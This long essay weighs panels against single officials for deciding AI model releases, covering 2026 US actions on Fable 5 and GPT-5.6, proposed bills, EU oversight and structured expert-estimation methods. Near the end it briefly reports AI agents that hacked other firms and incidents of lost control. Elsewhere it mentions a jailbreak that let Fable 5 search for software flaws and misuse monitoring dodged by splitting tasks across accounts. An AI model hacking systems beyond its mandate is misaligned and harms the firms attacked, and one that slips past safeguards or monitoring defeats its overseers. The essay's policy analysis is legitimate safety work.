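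Suppose a committee has two members, each equally likely to be a good judge, who always sees the right answer, or a poor one, who guesses. An outsider who sees them agree should raise their estimate of the chance that each member is a good judge from 50% to 60%. An outsider who sees them disagree should lower it to 33%, because two good judges would never disagree. Both members therefore gain from appearing to agree, even if they argued in private.

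Visser and Swank also found that concern for reputation makes the unconventional decision more attractive to committee members. A committee would normally make that decision only if its members had strong evidence and agreed about it, so making it causes them to look well informed. This would push members towards withholding a model if their panel releases almost every model, and towards releasing it if their panel usually withholds them.

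Expert panels don't always present a united front. Members of the FDA's committees vote publicly and all at once, so they can't agree on a common position at the last moment, and they often split. Members of a company panel that reports a single recommendation, as OpenAI's does, have ample opportunity to agree on a common position first.

Publishing a committee's discussion as well as its vote has mixed effects. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat studied the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. In 1993 its members learned that staff had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the committee agreed to publish them after five years. Hansen and colleagues compared meetings before and after the change, using software that sorts speech by topic. They expected newer members, who were still building their reputations,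 to respond more than long-serving members.

The newer members did respond more. They came better prepared for the opening review of the economy, with more figures and a wider range of topics. But when the committee turned to interest rates, they took less part in the debate and kept closer to the chairman's topics. To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how often other members later took up topics that a member had raised. By that measure newer members became more influential, which suggests that the better preparation mattered more than the conformity. The study couldn't show whether the committee set interest rates any better.

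Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members of the Federal Reserve's interest rate committee voiced fewer dissenting opinions once they knew that the public would read them, which makes the transcripts less useful for finding out who disagreed. A release panel could still publish its records after a delay. The Federal Reserve's five-year delay would be too long when a model lasts 10 to 15 months, but after one year outsiders could examine a decision about a model close to retirement while the people who made the decision were still in their jobs.

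### Pressure and dismissal

Suppose five panel members all think a model is too dangerous to release, but a powerful person wants it released, and each member gives in to pressure 30% of the time. If they give in independently, a majority votes for release 16% of the time, compared with 30% for one official. If release needs four votes, this falls to 3%.

Panel members are rarely pressured independently, because the pressure usually comes from one person with power over all of them. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines and named eight replacements two days later. The committee had no protection against a secretary who was willing to accept the publicity. Members with fixed, staggered terms are safer, as long as the law prevents their early removal. If one of five terms ends each year,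 a new president has to wait for the third vacancy to appoint a majority.

### The order against Fable 5

On his first day in office, President Trump rescinded a Biden-era requirement that companies share their safety tests (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). His executive order of 2 June 2026 only invited companies to give the government early access to their models, but ten days after he signed it, his administration used a compulsory power.

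Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public on 9 June. It supplied Mythos 5, a version without the same safeguards, only to organisations it trusted. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), at 5:21 pm on 12 June the company received a directive under export control law to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no way to sort its users by citizenship, so it shut off both models for everyone.

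The Commerce Department cited national security in its letter but gave no details. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards, that let Fable 5 search for software flaws. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company had looked at a demonstration in which the jailbreak found a few minor, known flaws, and it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It had told users at launch that nobody could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and it argued that recalling models over such a narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

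If Anthropic was right about the other models, the order did little to hinder attackers while depriving ordinary users of a great deal. But Anthropic was not a neutral source. It had confidentially filed to go public, and Fortune (2026) put its latest valuation at more than $900 billion. The government published no finding to compare with the company's account, so outsiders could not judge whether this was a wrongful hold.

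The episode supports the claim that a single department can act fast, since the Commerce Department stopped a very widely used product three days after its launch. Undoing the order took much longer. Anthropic executives, including the co-founder Tom Brown, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials, who told them that the restrictions would end once the company had dealt with the security concerns. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The letter came 18 days after the order, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

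By then, Anthropic had worked with the government on a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts. The Center for AI Safety reports that, according to Lutnick's letter, the company had also agreed to look for security risks itself, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Anthropic asked for a standard way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Such a standard would have given both sides a common basis for their arguments on 12 June.

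The choice of law also shaped the decision. Export controls regulate what foreigners may receive, so officials worried about a model's safeguards issued an order about its users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this an escalation in the use of export controls. The office of Rep. Lieu, a Democratic congressman who has proposed a law requiring a way to shut down AI systems, said the department had to use an export law "awkwardly" because it had nothing better.

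### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic negotiated, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials thought the model's abilities were close to those of Mythos.

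On 26 June OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, about 20 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI sent the government its customers' names and received feedback. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but Fable 5 was still offline at the time, and refusing would have been a considerable risk.

OpenAI published some reasons for thinking the model safe enough. It said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions, had not reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. OpenAI had also used 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to look for weaknesses in its safeguards. It said publicly that this kind of government access should not become "the long-term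 default".

According to Axios' source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. If every agency had to agree, the government was acting as a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, which makes wrongful holds more likely. Either way, no single official decided alone, although one cabinet secretary was the most visible person in both episodes.

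OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that on 7 July the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision. That statement is hard to reconcile with the request to restrict the model, the government's check on its first customers and Lutnick's announcement a week earlier that he had approved Fable 5. If criminals had then used GPT-5.6 in a serious attack, OpenAI could have cited the government's tests in its defence, and the White House could have cited its 7 July statement.

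### Critics of the informal system

Most critics objected more to the lack of rules than to the government having a say. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the arrangement "a backdoor licensing regime" built from old legal powers. Dean Ball, who once advised the Trump administration on AI, said the country had an informal licensing system with no consistent rules, limits on state power or public transparency. Without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour one company over another and leave the loser with no remedy. The Center for AI Safety reported that OpenAI was considering giving the government 5% of the company, as part of a proposal for other developers to give similar stakes. This would have given the government a financial interest in the releases it was vetting.

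Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a powerful model cleared. It wrongly predicted that officials would refuse every general release until they had a safety standard. They allowed both models out within about two weeks, before any standard existed. Its complaint still held, because nobody could tell from these releases what the next company would have to do. CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (2026) points to a TechCrunch article, published on the day of the wide release, about how little the public could learn of the government's evaluations.

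Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under President Biden, was more sympathetic. He thought the administration was right to set rules for powerful models, but that the country should never have needed to improvise them. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute blamed a lack of expertise inside the government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, has an operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do the work the administration's plan assigns it.

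### A secret framework and a voluntary accord

The June order set 1 August as the deadline for a framework for testing new models. By 3 August the White House was inviting companies to review a version of it, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). More than a month later, the White House still had not published the framework. A secret standard gives companies some idea of what officials want, but the public can't check whether officials apply it fairly.

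The next test was Astra, which OpenAI had rated Critical. The company gave the government access before releasing it, and Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Altman again called the review productive, this time in an on-stage interview with Lutnick. Neither man had much reason to criticise the process in public, since Altman needed good relations with the government and Lutnick was answerable for the review. When OpenAI decided at the end of September not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, it cited its own tests and did not cite a government order.

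At about the same time, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with Trump. Its four points focused on independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls a nonbinding accord. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also agreed to January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

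The accord leaves release decisions with the companies. An auditor may find that a company has broken its own rules, and a board may then demand an explanation, but neither has a vote on a launch. The government also keeps its informal influence, because every company has known since June that the Commerce Department can take a model offline in an afternoon.

### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have put forward several bills that would replace these improvised arrangements with law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft by Senate negotiators in September that would also have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws. By December three other proposals had become the main ones. Hashim and colleagues compared them and found that each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let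 the government block dangerous models. They differ in who examines a model and in what happens if the government does nothing:

| Bill | Who examines the model | Who can stop a release | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | A licensed verifier that the developer chooses | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | The developer may release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The government, through the Commerce Department | The developer may release |
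| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The new regulator, by withholding approval | The model stays unreleased |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The Secretary of Commerce | The developer may release a model that meets federal standards |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July, a few weeks after the Fable 5 dispute. The bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it imposed higher tiers of duties on developers that spend more on AI (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). It placed limits of 45 and 90 days on the Secretary's emergency orders, required a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and allowed the developer a hearing and court review.

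Under those rules, the Secretary could still have acted against Fable 5 within days, but would have had to put the evidence in a finding that a judge could examine. If Anthropic described the jailbreak correctly, it exposed a few minor flaws and would probably not have met the standard. The developer would also have known more clearly what it needed to fix. An official can therefore act quickly and still give reasons, by writing the finding first and defending it at a hearing later.

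Trahan's revised bill is the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. She is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally joined the bill. Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, praises the FRONTIER approach for handing technical decisions to outside experts. Verifiers could recruit these experts from AI companies, insurers and safety institutes. The experts would judge the evidence, but a political appointee would still decide whether to stop a release.

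Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. This requirement makes delay a much bigger concern, because a shortage of staff would hold up safe models, whereas under a regulator that can only block releases it may let dangerous ones through. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that the federal testing requirement in a separate policy blueprint would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

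The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in bringing the judgement inside the government. Its evaluators would work in the companies and test models before internal use and before release. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors, since there are only about five frontier labs. But the evaluators would ultimately work for the same administration as the Secretary who decides, so a Secretary who wanted a particular answer could put pressure on both the evidence and the verdict.

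The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a bill that promises due process and limits the Secretary's emergency power to halt models to cases of serious and immediate danger. Representative Celeste Maloy, the bill's only Republican sponsor, described it as bringing in "an outside set of eyes". The Secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, while most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, a single official could halt models with few of the standards or evaluators meant to guide that decision.

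None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a state could add its own veto. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model.

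### Commissions and single heads

All three bills would leave the final power with a department whose secretary the president can dismiss at will. Sunstein's alternative, a commission of perhaps five members, follows an older American model. An agency with one head, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, acts when that person signs, whereas a commission, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), acts by majority vote. The FTC's five members serve overlapping seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The president chooses the chair, who directs the staff and strongly influences the agenda, so the chair has more influence than the other members, although each has one vote.

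A commission can act fast if the law lets its chair act alone in an emergency. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, an official inquiry recommended replacing the five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission with a single administrator. President Carter kept the commission, but a reorganisation in 1980 let its chair act alone in an emergency at a nuclear plant. Similarly, the chair of an AI commission could suspend a model at once, and all five members could then vote on whether to lift the suspension.

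The main reason for choosing a commission has been to keep a president from controlling it, but American law now protects that independence much less than it did. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled that President Roosevelt could not remove an FTC commissioner over a policy disagreement. Congress had allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Court refused the same protection to the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but left the 1935 ruling in place for expert commissions without substantial executive power.

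In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several commissions, including the FTC, while their lawsuits continued. That December it heard *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the administration asked it to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, and most justices appeared sympathetic. The Court has suggested that the Federal Reserve is a special case because of its structure and history, but that reasoning would not cover a new AI regulator. A commission that could keep a company's product off the market would also have considerable executive power. Congress therefore can't rely on a for-cause clause to protect AI commissioners from a president who dislikes their votes.

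Supporters of presidential control see it as an improvement because voters can punish a president for a disastrous release but cannot vote out a commissioner with five years left to serve. The argument is stronger if voters can see who made the decision, but in the summer of 2026 the White House disowned the decision on GPT-5.6.

A commission whose members the president can dismiss keeps some advantages over a single head. Members who lose a vote can publish dissents, and the president needs the Senate's consent to fill the empty seats, though he may not need to fill them. When Trump removed the FTC's two Democrats in 2025, the remaining Republicans carried on without them. When he removed a member of the National Labor Relations Board that January, the board lost its quorum and could not decide cases for most of the year. If an AI commission lost its quorum, even dangerous models could be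 released under a law that required a vote to block them, while a law that required a vote to approve each release would hold back even safe ones.

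## Procedures that join a panel to a single decider

A company or regulator can set rules for how a panel forms its advice and how the official must treat it. Several established procedures of this kind are meant to draw on a panel's knowledge while leaving one person responsible for the decision. Most come from outside AI, and each addresses only some of the faults of groups and officials.

### Estimating in rounds

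Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A coordinator sends experts a question, and they answer separately. The coordinator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, ideally with reasons, and asks them to answer again. After two or more rounds, the average or median becomes the group's answer. Because the answers are anonymous, experts can't defer to the most senior person, and they can change their minds without embarrassment.

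In the first published test, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their final ones from 167 to 360. Nobody could check the answer, so the result shows only that the experts moved closer to agreement.

In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the accuracy of the Delphi method. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and equally accurate in two. They were more accurate than groups that met and talked in five studies, less accurate in one, and equally accurate in two. Many of the studies used students and simplified versions of the method, so the results may not carry over to experts. Rowe and Wright had earlier found that people who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less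 often than people who saw only numbers, but that their changes were more likely to be improvements.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) adds a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. Each expert first gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the chance that the true value lies between the first two. The experts then see each other's figures, discuss them and privately estimate again, and the coordinator averages the second set. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that the discussion is for sharing evidence and clearing up ambiguous wording, and that the experts don't have to agree at the end.

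There is some evidence that talking between estimates helps. In a 1973 experiment by David Gustafson and colleagues, groups that estimated, talked and estimated again were more accurate than groups that only talked and groups that only exchanged written estimates. On a release panel, the first private estimate also records what each member thought before hearing the chair.

### Weighting experts by test questions

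A release panel rarely has a long enough record to show which members deserve more weight. In 1991 the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed using test questions in place of that record. Besides the real questions, experts answer about ten questions from their own field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know. For each question, an expert gives three figures, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, that the true value is lower.

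If an expert's ranges are accurate, about one true value in ten will fall outside the outer two figures. An expert with accurate ranges would miss five or more of ten true values only 0.16% of the time, so an expert who misses that many is almost certainly overconfident. Cooke multiplies a score for accuracy by a score for how narrow the ranges are, and weights each expert by the product. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

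Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 professional studies. They repeatedly set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the results on the rest. Weighted panels beat equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combined accuracy with narrowness. They won because they gave much narrower ranges, and they did somewhat worse on accuracy alone. That could be a bad trade for a release panel, because a narrow range that leaves out a disaster is more dangerous than a wide one that includes it.

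The test questions also have to resemble the real ones. The trial of AI help for laboratory novices would have made a good test question, because experts made predictions before they knew the result. The question of whether a model will cause an epidemic has no close equivalent with a known answer.

### Judging the parts before the whole

Reviewers who form an overall impression early may interpret the rest of the evidence to fit it. In 2019 Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed the mediating assessments protocol to delay that impression. The decider first lists a few separate questions that matter to the decision. People then answer each question from the facts, as independently of the other answers as possible. The panel members discuss the decision as a whole only after every question has been answered, and they may then use their intuition.

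For an AI release, the questions might be how much the model could help an attacker, how well its safeguards resist attack, how soon monitoring would detect misuse, and whether the company could withdraw the model. A reviewer impressed by the safeguards would then be less likely to underrate the model's capabilities.

The best evidence for this approach comes from hiring. Kahneman used an early form of it in the 1950s, when he had Israeli army interviewers rate recruits on six traits before giving an overall score. In a 2022 reanalysis by Paul Sackett and colleagues, structured interview scores correlated with later job performance at 0.42, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. There is much less evidence on the full protocol.

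### Assigned critics and genuine dissenters

Janis recommended that groups at risk of groupthink appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured option regardless of their own view. In a 1986 experiment, David Schweiger and colleagues found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but had less satisfied members.

In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared genuine dissenters with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view matched the role, one whose own view contradicted it, and one whose view the group didn't know. The genuine dissenter stimulated more original thinking than any of the three. In related work, Nemeth found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for their existing position. These experiments measured the ideas and arguments people came up with, so they do not show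 that groups with a genuine dissenter reached the right answer more often.

A panel can find out whether it has a genuine dissenter by having members give private estimates before they talk. The chair can then ask those with the most unusual estimates to speak first. If everyone agrees, the panel can't create a genuine dissenter, but assigning a critic is a reasonable fallback.

### Answering the panel in writing

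An official who has to respond to a panel's advice in writing can still reject it, but can't ignore it without anyone noticing. *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023) compares the FDA with three other American health and environmental agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has the strictest duty to respond. When the EPA proposes an air-quality standard, the law requires it to summarize the main points of its scientific committee's advice and explain any departure from them.

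The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a similar procedure for its vaccine committee, but only in its own non-binding guidance. A director who disagreed with the committee was to send it a memo, let it reply and, if still unpersuaded, publish a notice for 30 days of public comment. In 2021 the director overruled the committee on COVID-19 boosters for workers at risk, and the CDC published no such notice. This suggests that an official in a hurry can skip such a procedure when nobody can enforce it.

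The FDA does not routinely explain why it rejects a committee's advice. It sometimes discusses the advice when it approves a drug, but not when it refuses one. A company that did the same would explain its releases but not its holds, so outsiders would learn little about wrongful holds.

It is hard to tell whether a duty to give reasons improves decisions. Daval and Kesselheim know of no study of how often the EPA departs from its committee's advice. Like other forms of accountability, this duty probably works best if the official knows about it before forming a view.

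### Whether an advisory panel should vote

If the official makes the decision, the panel could discuss the evidence without voting, as Robert Califf suggested for most FDA meetings. Most committee members want to keep voting. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports that 87% of 30 current and former members interviewed in 2024 gave voting the highest rating for importance. In a larger survey by 3D Communications, 95% of more than 400 members wanted to keep votes on the benefits and risks of products. People who vote may well overrate the value of voting, and neither survey measured whether votes led to better decisions.

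Daval and Kesselheim argue that a panel's yes-or-no vote on the actual decision lets everyone see whether the official followed it. If the panel only holds an open-ended discussion, the official can usually find a remark in the transcript to support either choice. The main objection is that a vote doesn't show how sure each member was.

Other agencies keep more of that information. Members of Medicare's evidence committee rate their confidence from 1 to 5. In 2018 the committee considered whether hospitals should have to perform a minimum number of open-heart valve operations before starting a less invasive kind. The average confidence that the evidence supported such a rule was 3.78, but individual ratings ran from 1 to 5, so an official who saw only the average would have missed a sharp disagreement. The CDC's committee votes on the exact wording of a recommendation, which prevents the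 "Yes, but only for children" problem. The EPA's committee writes long reports in which members can dissent and answer each other.

Daval and Kesselheim recommend that the FDA ask its advisers for both a yes-or-no vote and a confidence rating on a five-point scale. That seems right for AI releases too, but with probabilities instead of ratings. The official needs probabilities to weigh the risk, and the vote lets outsiders see whether the official took the advice. The panel also needs enough time to ask questions, deliberate and vote. FDA advisers typically have at most an hour and a half for this, in meetings that often last more than five hours.

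### Structured estimates of AI risk

Researchers began applying these methods to AI risk in 2025, mostly to cyberattacks. In a pilot study, Murray and colleagues held a two-hour online workshop. They told experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI, and asked how that would change if the group had a model that could solve a given hacking exercise. For each of five exercises, experts had seven and a half minutes to estimate alone, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models available at the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises.

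Of 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers also excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question. On a five-member release panel, one such misunderstanding could decide the result, which is a good reason to test the wording before anyone gives a figure.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, then used the IDEA protocol to estimate the risk from a whole ransomware attack. Of the 43 experts they approached, nine took part. Each had to give 50 sets of estimates twice, which took weeks or months. Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about an attack's chance of success at each step. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure for risk with AI that was a third of the figure without it. The researchers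 advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but argue that giving numbers lets experts see precisely where they disagree.

There are too few suitable experts to repeat this for every model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, notes that few people understand both AI development and a field such as biosecurity, and that consulting them is expensive. It describes simulating experts with language models as a promising alternative, provided the models follow the same structured process. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) explores panels made up entirely of such models.

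In the ransomware study, simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. When the researchers combined all the estimates, the humans' estimates implied a far larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which group was more accurate. The simulated experts disagreed less with each other, but that is weak evidence that they were right, because all five were the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing different characters.

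### Reviewing a safety case

A safety case is structured much like the mediating assessments protocol. It breaks the claim that a model is safe enough into smaller claims that reviewers can check one by one. If a case depends on five independent claims and reviewers are 95% confident in each, they should be only 77% confident in the whole. Stephen Barrett and colleagues (2025) proposed using a Delphi process, run with language models, to make such confidence figures more reproducible. Reviewers can still miss a danger that the company left out of its argument.

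The evaluator METR carried out an early external review of a company's risk report in 2025. In the report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 model sabotaging people's work, with catastrophic results, was very low but not negligible. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with all of the reasoning. Its review gave outsiders a second opinion from people who had seen more information than the public could. But both documents came out in October, five months after Anthropic released the model, so they could not influence the decision to release it.

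An outside review is also of limited use if nobody knows who has to act on it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the published safety policies of 12 companies and found that it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly addresses this problem. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code requires companies to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that this management works.

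### The EU's scientific panel

The EU has gone furthest in giving an outside panel a formal role. Under its AI Act, a panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Members serve two-year terms, publicly declare their interests and may not work for an AI model provider. The Commission appointed the first members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

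The panel cannot stop a release itself, and its strongest power is to issue a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an alert needs a simple majority of the members, or 31 of 60. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or ask the company for changes. If it decides to do nothing, it closes the alert.

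Any twenty panel members can ask the Commission to demand documents from a company, and the AI Office must give reasons if it refuses. Oddly, the regulation does not require reasons when the office closes an alert, which is the more serious decision. The Commission could fill this gap by adopting the EPA's rule.

The majority requirement for alerts may also be too high. An alert only starts an inquiry, so a false alarm does much less harm than a missed danger, which, by the earlier arithmetic on voting thresholds, is a reason to require fewer votes. Members' expertise ranges from law to cybersecurity. Perhaps ten could recognise a new kind of attack, and they would have to persuade 21 colleagues who know less about it.

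So far, the panel has mainly helped the AI Office ask better questions. It held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers disputed whether the AI Act applied. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel contributed questions to the office's requests for information from both companies, including whether the incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

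### An imagined release in ten days

Suppose a company wants to release a model that is good at finding software flaws. An official has ten days to decide, with advice from five reviewers.

On the first day, the official writes down the question, the options and their costs. The reviewers will estimate the chance that, within three months of a full release, criminals use the model in an attack that does $10 billion of damage. Holding the model for those three months would avoid the risk but cost $300 million in lost benefits. Releasing it only to customers whose identity the company has checked would cost $100 million and, the official assumes, remove four-fifths of the risk. The official also commits to using the average of the reviewers' final estimates and stays out of their discussions.

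The reviewers spend three days with the evidence, rating the model's capability, safeguards and monitoring separately. On the fourth day, each privately sends a coordinator an estimate. They discuss the estimates on the fifth and sixth days and send revised ones on the seventh:

| Reviewer | First estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 2% |
| B | 1% | 3% |
| C | 1% | 3% |
| D | 2% | 4% |
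| E | 8% | 8% |
| Average | 2.5% | 4% |
| Median | 1% | 3% |

The official had to choose the average or the median before seeing the estimates, because choosing afterwards would have let the official pick the outcome. With the first estimates, the median of 1% gives an expected cost of $100 million for a full release and $120 million for a limited one, so the official would release the model to everyone. The average of 2.5% gives costs of $250 million and $150 million, which favours a limited release.

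Reviewer E speaks first because E's estimate is the most unusual, and explains that attackers can avoid the monitoring by splitting a task across several accounts. The other four reviewers didn't know this, and they raise their estimates. At the new average of 4%, a full release would cost $400 million, a hold $300 million and a limited release $180 million. In the vote on the seventh day, four reviewers support a limited release and E supports a hold.

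On the eighth day, E submits a minority report arguing that criminals will pass the identity checks with false documents, so a limited release will remove only half of the risk. If E is right, a limited release would cost $300 million by the panel's estimate, the same as a hold, and $500 million by E's. The official can't answer this by pointing to the 4–1 vote, so on the ninth day the official has testers try to open 20 accounts with false documents, and three attempts succeed.

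On the tenth day, the official approves a limited release and publishes the reasons. The official writes that the checks stopped 17 of 20 attempts in the test, and that a limited release would cost less than a hold even if 38% of false applications got through, which is the top of the test's 95% confidence interval. At that rate, a limited release would cost $252 million. The official also accepts E's point about split tasks and requires the company to link related accounts before launch.

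The decision could still be wrong. All five reviewers relied on the company's tests, and if the tests missed a capability that put the true risk at 15%, a hold would have been better. The official may have chosen reviewers who tend to be optimistic, or may have promised investors the launch before the first day. The test lasted one day, but determined criminals would have months to find a way around the checks.

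The result also depends on the assumed damage from a successful attack, which the reviewers never judged. If that damage were $100 billion, a limited release would cost $900 million at the panel's estimate, while a hold would still cost only $300 million. Besides judging the probabilities, the panel should therefore review the costs, or at least be able to object to them in writing.

The next three months also will not show whether the panel judged well, because a limited release has a 99.2% chance of passing without such an attack if the panel's estimate is right, and a 98.4% chance if the true risk is twice as high.
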